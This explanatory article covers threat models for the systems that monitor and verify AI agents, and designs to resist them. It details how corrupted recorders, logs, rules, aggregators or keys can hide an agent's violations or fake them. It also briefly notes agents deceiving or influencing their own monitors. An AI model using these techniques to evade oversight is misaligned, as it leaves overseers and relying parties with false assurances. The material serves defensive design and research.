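# Attacks on the systems that verify AI agents, and how to defend against them

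## How AI agents are verified, and why the verifiers are a target

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to take actions such as opening files, querying databases, running other programs and sending messages, sometimes for hours with nobody watching. The company that runs the agent, its customers and its regulators all want to know whether the agent followed its rules. No person can follow every step, so they leave most of the watching to other systems. A monitor records what the agent does, one or more checkers compare the record with the rules, and another component combines the checkers' judgements into a single answer, often as short as "compliant". People then act on that answer without seeing the record behind it. An attacker who corrupts any of these components can change what those people believe about the agent without touching the agent itself.

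More came to depend on such answers in 2026. On December 3 the White House announced that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to hire external auditors of model safety by the end of the year, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The pledges are voluntary, and Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline to finish. In Illinois, audits will be a legal duty. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the largest AI developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, to retain an independent auditor every year from January 1, 2028.

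### One action, from record to signal

Take an agent that a medical research group runs on a shared supercomputer to analyse genetic data. Partway through the job, the agent asks to open a restricted database of patient records that belongs to another project. The agent is the subject, meaning the agent, operator or state whose behaviour someone wants to verify. (Many papers say "prover".)

*Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes how an attacker can hide instructions in a data file that the agent later reads and obeys. The agent runs with its user's full permissions, so if the user may open both projects' files, ordinary access controls let the agent open them too. AEGIS, a system Li and colleagues built to catch this kind of misuse, illustrates the steps in between.

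Before the job starts, AEGIS ties it to a signed profile of what the task requires: which files the agent may open, which network addresses it may contact, which tools it may run and how much data it may move. While the job runs, a small program inside the operating system intercepts six kinds of request, including requests to open a file, connect to a network address or start another program. It intercepts the attempt to open the patient database. Once a second, a collector on the same machine packs the list of accesses, the data counts and a fingerprint of the agent's process into a bundle and signs it with a secret key. The signature lets others check that nobody has altered the bundle since the key's holder signed it. The bundle is one kind of evidence, a term that also covers measurements, network captures and signed statements.

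The bundle then goes to a verifier, which is any person, program or device that examines evidence about the subject and issues a verdict. In AEGIS, the verifier is one central service. It compares the bundle with the profile, finds that the patient database lies outside the permitted files, and issues a verdict on a five-step scale from compliant to critical violation. It also records the verdict in a ledger where each entry depends mathematically on the one before, so later edits can be detected. Depending on the verdict, a separate component slows the job, cuts off the agent's access to shared files, suspends the job, or ends it and revokes the credentials. When Li and colleagues launched four kinds of attack on a real server, three times each, AEGIS caught every attack, with a median delay of about half a second.

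An agent can read some records in half a second, so a check that comes after the action may be too late. *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (Kahani, Barati and Addae, 2026) puts a monitor between the agent and its tools to check each tool call before it runs. The monitor forwards the call, removes the offending data from it, or blocks it. It keeps one history of the events it let through, which the agent works from, and a complete history for a compliance reviewer, which includes the blocked calls and the reasons for blocking them.

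Some designs use several verifiers and so need an aggregator, a node that combines their verdicts into one compliance signal. *Verifiability-First Agents*, an anonymous workshop submission from 2026, describes a design in which small "audit agents" read a log of signed receipts, one for each action. Some of their checks apply fixed rules, others use a statistical classifier, and others compare the agent's explanations with its assigned goals. A weighted formula combines the results into a single score, and a score below a set threshold raises an alert.

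The signal finally reaches a relying party, which is whoever acts on it. In the patient database example, that could be the hospital that owns the records, a data-protection regulator or an insurer. None of them is likely to open the log, so if the signal reads "compliant", the hospital goes on sharing its data.

A human audit has the same parts. Under the Illinois Act, the developer is the subject, its unredacted safety documents are part of the evidence, the auditor is the verifier, and the signed report is the verdict that the Attorney General and the public rely on. The Act entitles the auditor to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, but it lets the developer require the auditor to read them on the premises and restrict note-taking and copying. The subject therefore keeps some control over how the verifier handles the evidence.

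### Masking and fabrication

An adversary who corrupts this chain can want one of two results.

Masking makes a real violation look like compliance. Suppose the agent opened the patient database and copied a thousand records. Someone who controls the collector removes that access from the bundle before the collector signs it. The verifier receives a bundle with a valid signature and correctly reports that the bundle contains no violation.

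Fabrication makes compliant behaviour look like a violation. For example, the agent never accessed the database, but someone with the collector's key signs a bundle recording that it did. If the response is automatic, as in AEGIS, the false verdict can end a compliant job and revoke its owner's credentials before a person reviews it.

Even a verifier that nobody has compromised sometimes approves harmful actions and flags harmless ones. The monitor that Kahani and colleagues built depends on software that labels the kinds of personal data in each message. When they deliberately gave the labelling a 10 percent error rate for each category of data, up to 12 percent of attacks succeeded and up to 16 percent of harmless cases set off a false alarm. Unlike random error, an adversary chooses which case the verifier gets wrong. Ordinary errors also give adversaries some cover, because a mistake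 they caused looks like the others.

The people with something to gain are a mixed group:

- An operator gains from masking. A company whose agent has leaked customer data may face fines, lost contracts and a duty to report, and a clean signal postpones all of them.
- A rival gains from fabrication. A false violation can get a competitor's product suspended or frighten off its customers, and the damage may be done well before the competitor clears its name.
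- An insider may want either. An administrator who used the agent to take records wants the trace gone. One with a grudge, or a bribe, may want to plant a violation that never happened.
- An intruder usually masks first, to hide the theft. Fabricated violations elsewhere can then keep the investigators busy, or shut down a job that the intruder wants stopped.

The agent itself also belongs on the list. The Illinois Act counts it as a critical safety incident if a model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's monitoring, provided the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

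An auditor can be corrupted without a break-in. An auditor whose fee depends on a good result has a reason to overlook a bad one, and the Illinois Act forbids such fees. It also bars a developer from hiring an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. These rules remove the crudest incentives, but the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who hopes for next year's contract has some reason to be lenient.

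### Crashes and Byzantine faults

Engineers have long built systems that keep working when a component fails. The easiest failure to plan for is a crash, in which a component stops and sends nothing more, because the other components can detect this with a timer and carry on. In a Byzantine fault, a component may behave in any way, including sending different answers to different parties. The name comes from a puzzle about Byzantine generals who must agree on a plan by messenger while some of them are traitors.

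An example with invented numbers shows the difference. Three verifiers score the agent's conduct from 0 (a clear violation) to 1 (clear compliance). The aggregator averages the scores it receives and raises an alarm if the average is below 0.5. The agent has read the patient database, and a working verifier would give it 0.3.

| What happens to the third verifier | Scores received | Average | Result |
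|---|---|---|---|
| It works | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.30 | Alarm |
| It crashes | 0.3, 0.3 | 0.30 | Alarm |
| An adversary controls it | 0.3, 0.3, 1.0 | 0.53 | No alarm |

The crash removes one verifier but doesn't change the result, as long as the aggregator does not count a missing score as compliance. The corrupted verifier reverses the result, even though the other two worked correctly. It can also cause a compliant agent to be reported for a violation. If three honest verifiers each give a score of 0.7, the aggregator reports no violation, but if the third score becomes 0, the average falls to 0.47 and the aggregator reports one.

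A corrupted verifier answers on time, in the right format and with a valid signature, so a timer can't detect it. It may give correct verdicts for months before giving a false one in a case that matters. It may also report "compliant" to the operator and "violation" to the regulator, leaving each with a signed statement and no reason to doubt it.

A Byzantine fault can come from a software bug or a damaged memory chip as well as from an attacker, and a system designed for the worst behaviour covers all of these cases. This protection usually requires extra verifiers and a stricter quorum, which is the number of verifiers that must agree before a result counts.

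### Designs that take the verifier's honesty for granted

Several recent designs defend against a hostile agent but do not consider a hostile verifier. Li and colleagues state this exclusion openly. Their attacker can plant instructions in shared files, hijack agents, and watch the timing and volume of network traffic, but does not start with administrator rights, break into the verifier or the job scheduler, or obtain the verifier's signing keys. They also assume that the defender controls the collectors on every machine. *Verifiability-First Agents* describes the component that signs every receipt only as "trusted", although it runs as a local service and an intruder who took over the machine might well reach its key.

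Assuming that the verifier is sound is a sensible starting point. A poisoned data file can give an attacker control of an agent, but that step doesn't also give them control of the verifier. The assumption also lets researchers measure the checks, since any missed attack must come from a gap in the rules or the checks. In a controlled version of their tests, Li and colleagues switched off four specialised checks one at a time, and each time exactly one of the four attacks got through. A bare policy that looked only at file paths caught none of them. These results help someone decide which checks to install, but they would be hard to interpret if the verifier might also have been giving false results.

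But they give a designer no information about an attacker who reaches the verifier. One central service judges every agent on the cluster, so whoever controls it can hide any agent's misbehavior or frame an innocent one. The safeguards around the service would not expose the attacker. A signature proves that the key-holder signed the evidence, not that the evidence is true. The chained ledger only reveals edits made after an entry is recorded, so it would not catch a verdict that was false from the start.

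How much this matters depends on the relying party. A computing centre that installs AEGIS to protect its own data has little reason, as an institution, to corrupt the verifier, and its main worry is intruders and insiders. A regulator who asks whether the centre let agents into patient records is in a much weaker position, because the centre may have something to hide and it runs the collectors, the verifier and the ledger.

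Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) designed *PAL*M*, a system that lets a developer prove facts about a large model, such as which data it was trained on, to a regulator or other outsider who may not see the data or the model. They assume that the adversary controls the host machine, including its disks, network traffic and all memory outside a protected area. They trust two pieces of hardware, an Intel processor that isolates the protected area and Nvidia's H100 graphics processor. The hardware produces a signed statement of what ran, a technique known as attestation. Engineers call such a component the root of trust because they assume it is correct and derive their other assurances from it.

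This means the relying party no longer has to trust the operator or its administrators. The researchers used a formal verification tool to confirm that the protocol keeps its guarantees under their threat model. The relying party has to trust the chip makers instead, who will usually have less at stake in whether a particular model passes. One exception is Nvidia, which is among the six companies that agreed to hire an auditor and would be both the subject and the maker of the trusted hardware when its own models are checked.

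Most of the remaining open problems are ones the threat model excludes. Chantasantitam and colleagues acknowledge that side channels (indirect clues such as the timing of a computation) can leak secret keys, but leave them to other defences. They also exclude denial of service, so a relying party needs its own rule for what to conclude when the evidence never arrives. Finally, they exclude physical attacks, such as tapping the connection between processor and memory or swapping one graphics processor for another. Excluding physical attacks is a particular problem for a regulator, because the operator under suspicion often has the machine in its own building.

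## Listing what can be corrupted and what each corruption achieves

A threat model is a written statement of who might attack a system, which parts they could reach and what they could do there. Many designs for monitoring agents have one that covers the agent, and sometimes the machine it runs on, but the verification system needs its own. The designer should write it first, because a voting rule or a protected log only helps against attacks that somebody thought to list.

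The list is most useful when organised by component. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reviews 116 papers and objects to the usual practice of sorting threats by type, such as "injection" or "poisoning". Two attacks of the same type may need defences in different places, so the type doesn't tell a designer where to put a control. Chu also argues formally that a control on one layer of an agent system cannot detect an attack confined to another. By the same reasoning, a perfect check on the agent's tool calls doesn't protect against a corrupted aggregator.

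Researchers have studied these parts of the system much less than the agent itself. Only 16 of the 116 papers deal mainly with governance and alignment. Slow-acting attacks on the three upper layers (coordination between agents, outside suppliers, and governance) account for 9 of the 144 entries in Chu's classification. Chu did the sorting alone, so the exact counts could change a little.

### What each component gives an attacker

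Besides masking and fabrication, a corrupted component can do harm in three ways. Withholding means failing to deliver evidence or a verdict. Equivocation means giving different parties conflicting versions of the same record or verdict. Leaking means passing confidential material to someone who should not have it. The last column of the table gives the trace an investigator might find.

| Component | Masking | Fabrication | Withholding, equivocation, leaking | Trace |
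|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorder | Leaves the violation out | Records an event that never happened | All three | None in its own log; a mismatch if something else recorded the same events |
| Evidence store | Deletes or edits the entry | Deletes the entry that gave permission | All three | A gap in the log, or a mismatch with an outside copy |
| Rules and reference data | Loosens a rule | Tightens a rule | Equivocation, if checkers get different versions; leaks what the rules do not cover | A changed file, if someone kept the approved version |
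| Checker | Passes a bad record | Fails a good record | All three | A verdict that a second checker cannot reproduce |
| Aggregator | Ignores "violation" verdicts | Ignores "compliant" verdicts | Withholding and equivocation; leaks verdicts but not evidence | A signal that does not follow from the signed verdicts |
| Signing keys | Sign a cleaned record | Sign a false record | Equivocation, by signing two versions; leaks only if the key also unlocks data | Valid signatures that the owner has no record of making |
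| Software supply chain | Depends on the component it reaches | Depends on the component it reaches | Depends on the component it reaches | Code that differs from the reviewed version; unexpected network traffic |

The recorder deserves the most attention because every later component works from its output. *HANSARD* (2026), a design for investigating failures among cooperating agents, includes a "colluding recorder" that controls part of the logging system and can omit, reorder or invent entries. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers planted 28 omissions and fabrications in the log that an agent's own software kept about itself. That log was a hash chain, a linked record like the ledger in AEGIS, and checking the chain revealed none of the 28. A log kept outside the agent's software revealed them all. The number of cases is small, but the result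 is expected because a hash chain only exposes changes made after an entry is logged.

An attacker who reaches the evidence store but not the recorder can do less. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) lists four attacks open to them: editing entries, deleting them, reordering them, and showing different histories to different verifiers. Its defences cover entries written before the break-in, but cannot guarantee the truth of anything written after the attacker has taken over the whole machine. Most agents, however, keep a simple log file that a malicious tool can overwrite, according to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026).

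Deleting a log entry can fabricate a violation as well as mask one. Suppose the agent in the medical research group did have permission to open the patient database. If someone deletes the entry that granted it, a lawful access looks like a violation. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* therefore requires proof that an agent broke its rules to include a complete log of permissions.

If the rules are corrupted, every other component can work correctly and the system will still produce the wrong answer. In AEGIS, adding the patient database to the task's list of permitted files would make the prohibited access count as compliant. The recorder would record the access, the checker would find the database on the list, and the signature would be valid.

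The monitored agent may be able to influence a monitor, so the threat model should include it as a possible attacker. A corrupted checker leaves better evidence, because a second checker can repeat its work if someone has kept the record. An aggregator is even easier to check, since anyone who has the signed verdicts can redo the arithmetic. But if there is only one aggregator and the relying party never sees the verdicts behind its signal, honest verifiers can't prevent a corrupted aggregator from sending a false one.

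An attacker can withhold results without falsifying any records. *VET Your Agent* (2025) treats the operator of the host machine as the main adversary and considers an operator who discloses only selected results. Each disclosed result is genuine, so it passes a signature check. To detect that others are missing, the verifier needs an independent count of how many results there should be.

A threat model is more useful if it states how many keys an attacker can steal before the guarantees fail. For example, the design in *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) relies on four trusted components: the software that signs the agent's outputs, its private key, the registry of authorised operators, and the verifier program. The paper examines what happens if one operator's key is stolen, but excludes the case where the keys of the parties at both ends are stolen.

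### SAGA and its Provider

*SAGA* (Syros, Suri and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that controls which AI agents may contact each other. Suppose Alice's calendar agent needs to arrange a meeting with Bob's. Alice and Bob have already registered with a central service called the Provider, which uses an outside identity service to confirm that they are human. They have then registered their agents. Bob's entry contains a supply of one-time keys and a contact policy that sets out who may contact his agent and how often.

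When Alice's agent asks to contact Bob's, the Provider checks the policy and a counter of past contacts. If the request passes, the Provider gives Alice's agent the address of Bob's agent and a one-time key. The two agents use that key to set up a shared secret, and Bob's agent issues a token that expires after a certain time or number of requests. They then talk directly until the token expires, after which Alice's agent has to go back to the Provider.

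The Provider therefore combines several components from the table. Its database holds the rules and records, its access control engine is the checker, and its protocol manager handles incoming and outgoing messages. Syros and colleagues assumed that nobody could tamper with the registries, and that the Provider would follow the protocol and at worst study the data that passed through it.

Two of SAGA's designers later dropped that assumption. In *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries*, Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru (2026) treated the protocol manager, the access control engine and the database as separate attack surfaces and carried out 16 attacks from them. They started each attack from a component the attacker already controlled, so their results show what a compromised Provider can do but not how often one will be compromised. They do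 point to insiders at cloud companies and known flaws that let one customer's software interfere with another's as possible causes.

Running several copies of the Provider with Raft, the method suggested for SAGA, would not have prevented the attacks. Raft handles copies that crash but not copies that send false information, so an attacker who controls a minority of the copies, including the leader, can still carry out the attacks.

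| Category | Attacks | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping users out | 2 | The database discards a registration and reports success |
| Breaking the link between agents and people | 1 | The protocol manager skips the identity check |
| Extracting private data | 2 | The protocol manager saves a user's email address and password |
| Preventing owners from managing agents | 2 | The protocol manager confirms a revocation but does not carry it out |
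| Allowing forbidden contact | 4 | The access control engine approves a request that the policy forbids |
| Blocking permitted contact | 5 | The access control engine refuses a request that the policy allows |

Eight attacks mainly damaged integrity (the data or decisions were wrong), six mainly damaged availability (someone could not use the system), and two mainly damaged confidentiality. A relying party has more reason to care whether the error hides a violation or harms someone who complied than which of these properties was broken.

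Two of the attacks that allow forbidden contact are plain maskings. In one, the access control engine approves the request regardless of the policy. In the other, the database changes the policy when sending it to the engine, so an uncorrupted engine checks the request against a false rule. The other two attacks in that category give away one-time keys in bulk, so that an attacker can try to start new sessions later without asking the Provider. Laws and colleagues show the harm unwanted contact can do with a transcript in which a malicious agent asks for a colleague's travel expenses, also asks for his bank account number, and gets both.

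The false revocation is also a form of masking, and perhaps a more dangerous one. An owner who discovers that an agent is misbehaving orders the Provider to revoke it. The Provider confirms the order but doesn't carry it out, so the owner believes the agent is out of the system while other agents can still find it. This is also equivocation, because the owner and everyone else have different versions of the agent's status. Skipping the identity check masks the lack of a verified owner. The system lists one anyway, and nobody can trace the agent's actions to a person.

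A corrupted Provider can wrongly block compliant agents in four ways. It can refuse a permitted request, alter a policy to forbid all contact, count one contact as several so that an agent uses up its allowance, or delete an agent's one-time keys so that nobody can reach it. A fifth attack in the same category rewrites a policy at registration, which could allow or block contact with the agent.

These errors differ in who is likely to complain. An owner whose agent cannot reach a permitted partner will probably notice that work has stopped. After a masking, the agent that got through has no reason to report it, and the owner on the other side may see nothing unusual. Leaks are even harder to notice, because they need not change any stored data. The replicated Provider and planted test requests that Laws and colleagues designed as defences would not stop a leak.

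Some corruptions are also harder to repair than others. Restarting a component from a clean copy restores the contact rules, but an unverified user stays registered until someone checks the whole registry against the identity service. SAGA allows one account per person, so a corrupted registration can keep its owner out even after the restart. Stolen passwords remain useful to the thief, especially if the owner used them elsewhere. A threat model should therefore note both the trace each corruption leaves and what would still be wrong after the repair.

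### Attackers who cannot afford to be caught

The same weakness can be serious against one attacker and minor against another, depending on how much being discovered would harm them. An open attacker does not mind if others notice and can keep trying. If each attempt has a 5 percent chance of success, fifty independent attempts give a 92 percent chance that at least one works. A covert adversary cheats only if the chance of being caught is low enough, and repeated attempts raise that chance. If each attempt has a 10 percent chance of being detected, the chance of getting through twenty unnoticed is 12 percent.

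Aumann and Lindell, in *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (2007), worked this idea out for parties who compute something together without trusting one another. Their protocols have a deterrence factor, ε, the minimum probability that the honest parties detect an attempt to cheat. The attempt may still succeed. In their basic protocol, one party prepares two scrambled copies of the computation and the other opens one at random to inspect it, so ε is one half. With ten copies, ε is nine tenths. The probability has to be measured per attempt, because a party that cheats in one run out of a hundred can be caught in at most one of them.

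In its simplest form, the deterrence condition is:

chance of detection × cost of being caught > gain from cheating

Suppose a company can save $2 million by hiding a data leak, but would lose $8 million if the regulator discovered the cover-up. The expected cost of hiding it is $0.8 million if the chance of detection is 10 percent and $2.4 million if it is 30 percent, so hiding the leak pays only when the chance is below 25 percent.

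This version assumes that the company keeps the $2 million even if the regulator finds out. Asharov and Orlandi, in *Calling out Cheaters* (2012), give the condition for a cheater who gains nothing from a failed attempt:

ε > (Uc − Uh) / (Uc − Uf)

Here Uh is the payoff from honesty, Uc the payoff from cheating successfully and Uf the payoff from being caught. If Uh = 0, Uc = 2 and Uf = −8, the threshold is 2/10, or 20 percent.

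The formula also shows why detection alone may not deter cheating. Suppose only one customer discovers the cover-up and can't prove it to anyone else. The company denies everything and loses $0.5 million of that customer's business. Uf is now −0.5, and the threshold rises to 2/2.5, or 80 percent. Asharov and Orlandi worry especially that a private citizen who accuses a powerful company won't be believed without evidence. Their protocol gives the party that detects cheating a certificate that anyone can check. The certificate must not reveal that party's private data. It must also be impossible to forge, or a defense against masking could be used to fabricate evidence against an innocent party.

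A cheater may also stop responding when it sees a check it would fail, which leaves the verifier with a suspicion but no certificate. Asharov and Orlandi prevent this by making the party hand over its answers to every possible check before the party learns which one the verifier chose. The answers come in a form that lets the verifier read only one of them.

Deterrence can also fail for reasons that have more to do with the people than with the protocol. If an intruder uses a stolen signing key, the key's owner is held responsible. An employee about to leave, or a criminal group abroad, may have little to lose. If the gain is larger than the penalty, in the simple version even certain detection does not deter. Attackers also act on their own estimate of the risk, and someone who has practised on a private copy of the system may believe the risk is close to zero. Deterrence is therefore a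 poor basis for keeping intruders out, though it is a reasonable one for checking a company that wants to stay in business.

### The Trivy compromise of March 2026

Trivy is a free program that checks software for known security flaws, and many organisations run it automatically whenever they build a new version of their products. In March 2026 attackers altered it so that it stole passwords and keys from the machines it ran on. Aqua Security, the company behind Trivy, gives a first-hand account in *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026).

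In late February the attackers exploited a configuration mistake in Trivy's build automation and stole a privileged access token. The Trivy team disclosed the incident on March 1 and replaced its credentials, but missed some that still worked. On March 19 the attackers used those credentials to redirect 76 of the 77 version labels on the component that runs Trivy inside build systems. An organisation that requested the same version as the day before could now receive altered code. The attackers also published a fake new release of the scanner. The team contained the attack in about three hours, though the altered component remained a danger for about twelve hours. On March 22 the team found that the attackers had got back in and published two more malicious versions.

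The altered component collected secrets from the build machine, encrypted them, and sent them out. It then ran the real scan, so users saw the output they expected. This counts as a leak in the table because Aqua Security does not report any changed scan results. But since the component ran before the scan and started it, it could presumably have changed the report too, and a user who judged the scanner by its output would have had no warning.

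The forgery left traces. The attackers had copied the author names, dates and descriptions of earlier changes to the code, but their forgeries lacked the originals' signature from GitHub, the site that hosts the project. Some forged changes were dated 2021 or 2022 although they built on code from March 2026. But GitHub displayed an "Immutable" badge beside the altered versions. Aqua Security now advises users to request code by its exact fingerprint, because someone with enough access can move a version label to different code.

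The European Commission, one of the victims, received a compromised version of Trivy through its normal software updates. CERT-EU (2026), the cybersecurity service of the EU institutions, concluded with high confidence that the attackers used Trivy to steal a key to the Commission's Amazon cloud account on March 19. The Commission's security team received its first alerts five days later. The attackers took about 91.7 gigabytes of compressed data, including names and email addresses, from a web hosting service, affecting up to 71 of its clients. *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (Hartman, 2026) reports that the security firm Mandiant estimated the wider campaign affected more than 1,000 environments of online software services.

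Deterrence would have done little here. The malicious code contained a comment naming TeamPCP, a known criminal group. Aqua Security considers the label plausible but acknowledges that it could be false. The attackers only had to stay hidden long enough to collect the keys.

*Poisoned cPGuard update hits thousands of web hosting servers* (Zorz, 2026) describes a similar attack in November on another security tool, cPGuard, a security suite for web servers. The attacker used a stolen key to upload false updates. In a little over 70 minutes, about 2,950 customer servers installed the update and ran it with full administrator rights. The maker, OPSShield, said that about ten hours had passed between the attacker's first probe and the false update, and linked this speed to attackers' use of AI tools. It did not yet know how the attacker had obtained the key, and its logs did not contain the exact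 request that had let the attacker into its billing server.

For a verification system, the entry for software suppliers should therefore record their names, how quickly an update reaches the verifiers, who could stop it, and which keys the updated program could read in the meantime. If a checker installs updates automatically on the same machine as its signing key, an attacker could steal the key before anyone knows that the update is false.

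## Setting how many verifiers must agree

Running several verifiers can protect a relying party from a corrupted verifier, but the designer has to decide how many must report a violation before the system acts. Raising that number makes it harder for corrupted verifiers to invent a violation but easier for them to hide one.

### With a trusted aggregator

Suppose n verifiers examine the same evidence and send signed verdicts to an aggregator that everyone trusts. The aggregator raises an alarm when at least k verifiers report a violation. An attacker controls f of the verifiers and can make them send any verdict or none.

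An attacker may try to fabricate a violation when the agent has complied. Every honest verifier reports compliance, so only the f corrupted verifiers accuse the agent. They can force a false alarm if f is at least k. To prevent this, k must be at least f + 1.

An attacker who wants to mask a violation can make the f corrupted verifiers answer "compliant" or stay silent, but the n − f honest verifiers will all report it. The aggregator raises the alarm only if at least k verifiers report a violation, so k can be at most n − f. If k is higher, the attacker can suppress every alarm.

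The two conditions together are:

f + 1 ≤ k ≤ n − f

These limits leave a possible value for k only if n ≥ 2f + 1. Three verifiers can therefore withstand one corrupted verifier and five can withstand two, and in both cases k must be a bare majority. Six verifiers can still withstand only two corrupted ones, but the designer can set k to either 3 or 4.

*Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) proves that the same limit holds for every decision rule, including rules that use timeouts. A case with four verifiers, two of them corrupted, shows why. Two verifiers report a violation and two report compliance. Either the agent broke a rule and the attacker controls the two reporting compliance, or the agent complied and the attacker controls the two reporting a violation. The aggregator receives the same four messages in both cases, so it gives the same answer in both, and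 that answer is wrong in one of them.

The limit applies to verdicts given without evidence. If a verifier can attach evidence that anyone can check, such as a signed order naming a different payee from the one the agent paid, one valid accusation is enough. A corrupted verifier can't produce that evidence against a compliant agent unless it can forge the signature. The system then needs only f + 1 verifiers, so that at least one honest verifier examines each case. It makes sense to ask for checkable evidence wherever the rules allow it, and to vote only in the remaining cases.

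### When honest verifiers make mistakes

So far we have assumed that honest verifiers are always right. Suppose instead that each one catches 90 percent of violations and wrongly accuses a compliant agent 5 percent of the time, and that their mistakes are independent. The table gives the results for five verifiers. In the "caught" columns the corrupted verifiers never report a violation, and in the "false alarm" columns they always do.

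| Corrupted verifiers | k = 1: caught | k = 1: false alarm | k = 3: caught | k = 3: false alarm | k = 5: caught | k = 5: false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.999% | 22.6% | 99.1% | 0.12% | 59.0% | 0.00003% |
| 1 | 99.99% | 100% | 94.8% | 1.4% | 0% | 0.0006% |
| 2 | 99.9% | 100% | 72.9% | 14.3% | 0% | 0.01% |
| 3 | 99% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.25% |

With k = 1, an attacker has almost no chance of masking a violation, but one corrupted verifier can falsely accuse any agent. Even without an attacker, more than a fifth of compliant tasks set off an alarm. With k = 5, one silent verifier is enough to hide any violation, and honest mistakes alone hide about four violations in ten.

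The middle setting, k = 3, is the only one that withstands two corrupted verifiers, but it does so less reliably than the formula suggests. If the two corrupted verifiers stay silent, all three honest ones must catch the violation, which has a probability of 0.9³, or 72.9 percent. If the two always accuse, one mistaken accusation from an honest verifier is enough to cause a false alarm, which happens in 14.3 percent of compliant tasks. An attacker who wants just one false alarm can wait for that mistake, and the chance of at least one over ten compliant tasks is 79 percent. An agent that needs to break the rules only once escapes detection 27 percent of the time, but the chance of hiding five violations in a row is about 0.15 percent.

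A designer who expects at most one corrupted verifier can set k to 2, 3 or 4. Setting k = 2 catches 99.6 percent of violations when one verifier is silent, but gives false alarms on 18.5 percent of compliant tasks when one always accuses. With k = 4, those figures fall to 65.6 percent and 0.05 percent. The choice depends on how harmful a missed violation is compared with a false accusation.

The formula can also leave room for honest mistakes. He and Yu (2026), in *The Honest Quorum Problem*, studied committees of AI validators that approve changes to computer systems. They added two allowances to the usual count of corrupted members. For an alarm rule, e is the largest number of honest verifiers likely to accuse a compliant agent in the same case, and u is the largest number likely to miss the same violation. The condition becomes:

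f + e < k ≤ n − f − u

This requires n to be greater than 2f + e + u. Five verifiers with k = 3 can therefore withstand two corrupted verifiers if the honest ones make no mistakes, or one corrupted verifier and one mistake by an honest verifier in either direction. In the example above, the chance that at most one of four honest verifiers misses a violation is 94.8 percent, which matches the detection rate in the table.

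The allowances have to come from tests, and they apply only to the committee that was tested. He and Yu recommend that the results expire, typically after 30 days, and that the operator discard them immediately if the model behind any validator changes. The tests also have to measure how often several verifiers make the same mistake together, because this can't be determined from their individual error rates.

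Zanolini arrived at the same inequality from a different kind of fault. Suppose b monitors are fully corrupted, a can only be fooled into approving a bad action, and r can only be fooled into rejecting a good one. A counting rule works if a + r + 2b is less than n. Separate terms for a and r matter because the two numbers can be very different.

Zanolini tested this with twelve monitors that checked whether an AI agent should pay a supplier's invoice. The monitors were four small language models, each run separately on three different sources. A forged record could fool up to four monitors into approving a fraud, and a misleading note attached to a correct payment could fool up to ten into rejecting it. No fixed threshold handles both attacks, because the rule would have to require at least five approvals to withstand the forgery but no more than two to let the correct payment through.

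On a mixture of attacked and unattacked payments, majority voting blocked 57 percent of the correct payments, and requiring the best fixed number of verifiers to agree still blocked 33 percent. In an earlier trial, requiring unanimous approval blocked 98.5 percent. These rules approved almost no fraud, so they would all have scored well on a test that measured only missed fraud.

### When one verifier can stop everything

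Some designers let any verifier stop the work. *Specifying AI-SDLC Processes* (Prifti, De Meo and Provetti, 2026) presents a language in which software teams specify what their AI agents may do and which checks must come first. Each verifier, called a validator in the paper, gives a task a pass, a warning or a blocker. The team chooses how many passes a task needs, from one to all, but a single blocker stops the task regardless.

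One simulation started with five honest validators, which were right 70 percent of the time, and replaced them one by one with validators that approve everything. When approval had to be unanimous, fewer than 1 percent of bad tasks got through with up to two validators corrupted, 2.2 percent with three, and 14.8 percent with four. When a majority was enough, 2.2 percent got through with only two corrupted.

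When approval must be unanimous and four validators are corrupted, the result depends on the one honest validator left, which passes 14.8 percent of bad tasks. With three corrupted, two honest validators must both pass the same bad task, which happens 2.2 percent of the time (0.148²). An honest validator is wrong 30 percent of the time but passes only 14.8 percent of bad tasks, presumably because many of its wrong answers are warnings, which also prevent unanimous approval. The rates can be multiplied because the simulated validators err independently, so real validators that share a weakness would pass more bad tasks.

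Prifti and colleagues then simulated a validator that blocks everything. A single one stopped every good task under all four voting policies they tried.

The stated reason for choosing this design is that a false pass goes unnoticed, while a false blocker causes a visible halt and a log entry giving the validator's name and reason. Each halt requires one human decision, and a validator that keeps blocking soon stands out. The team can then cap the validator so that it still takes part but can no longer block, or add another validator to watch for unusual patterns in the verdicts.

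This works well against a broken validator that blocks everything. It works less well against an attacker, who would more likely block a few chosen tasks, such as a rival team's release or an urgent security fix, and give a plausible reason each time. Those blocks would be hard to distinguish from honest mistakes. In another of the simulations, with three honest validators that were right only half the time, blockers halted about half of all good tasks. A reviewer would learn little from a log entry naming a validator in a committee that makes so many mistakes.

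Needing only one human decision per halt is also less reassuring when an attacker controls the number of halts. If an attacker blocks 300 tasks a day and each takes ten minutes to review, the reviewers have 50 hours of work a day. They may start approving tasks without reading them, which would let real violations through. Capping a validator carries a similar risk, because an attacker could make an honest validator look overcautious and persuade the team to remove its power to block.

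Prifti and colleagues also suggest looser voting policies, but in their own simulation these don't help as long as a single blocker overrides the vote. Requiring two blockers would help. In the earlier example with five verifiers, moving from k = 1 to k = 2 cuts the false alarm rate with one hostile accuser from 100 percent to 18.5 percent, while detection with one silent verifier falls only from 99.99 to 99.6 percent. Giving every verifier a veto is easier to justify when a delay does little harm and a bad action is irreversible, such as deleting a hospital's only copy of its records.

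### Without a trusted aggregator

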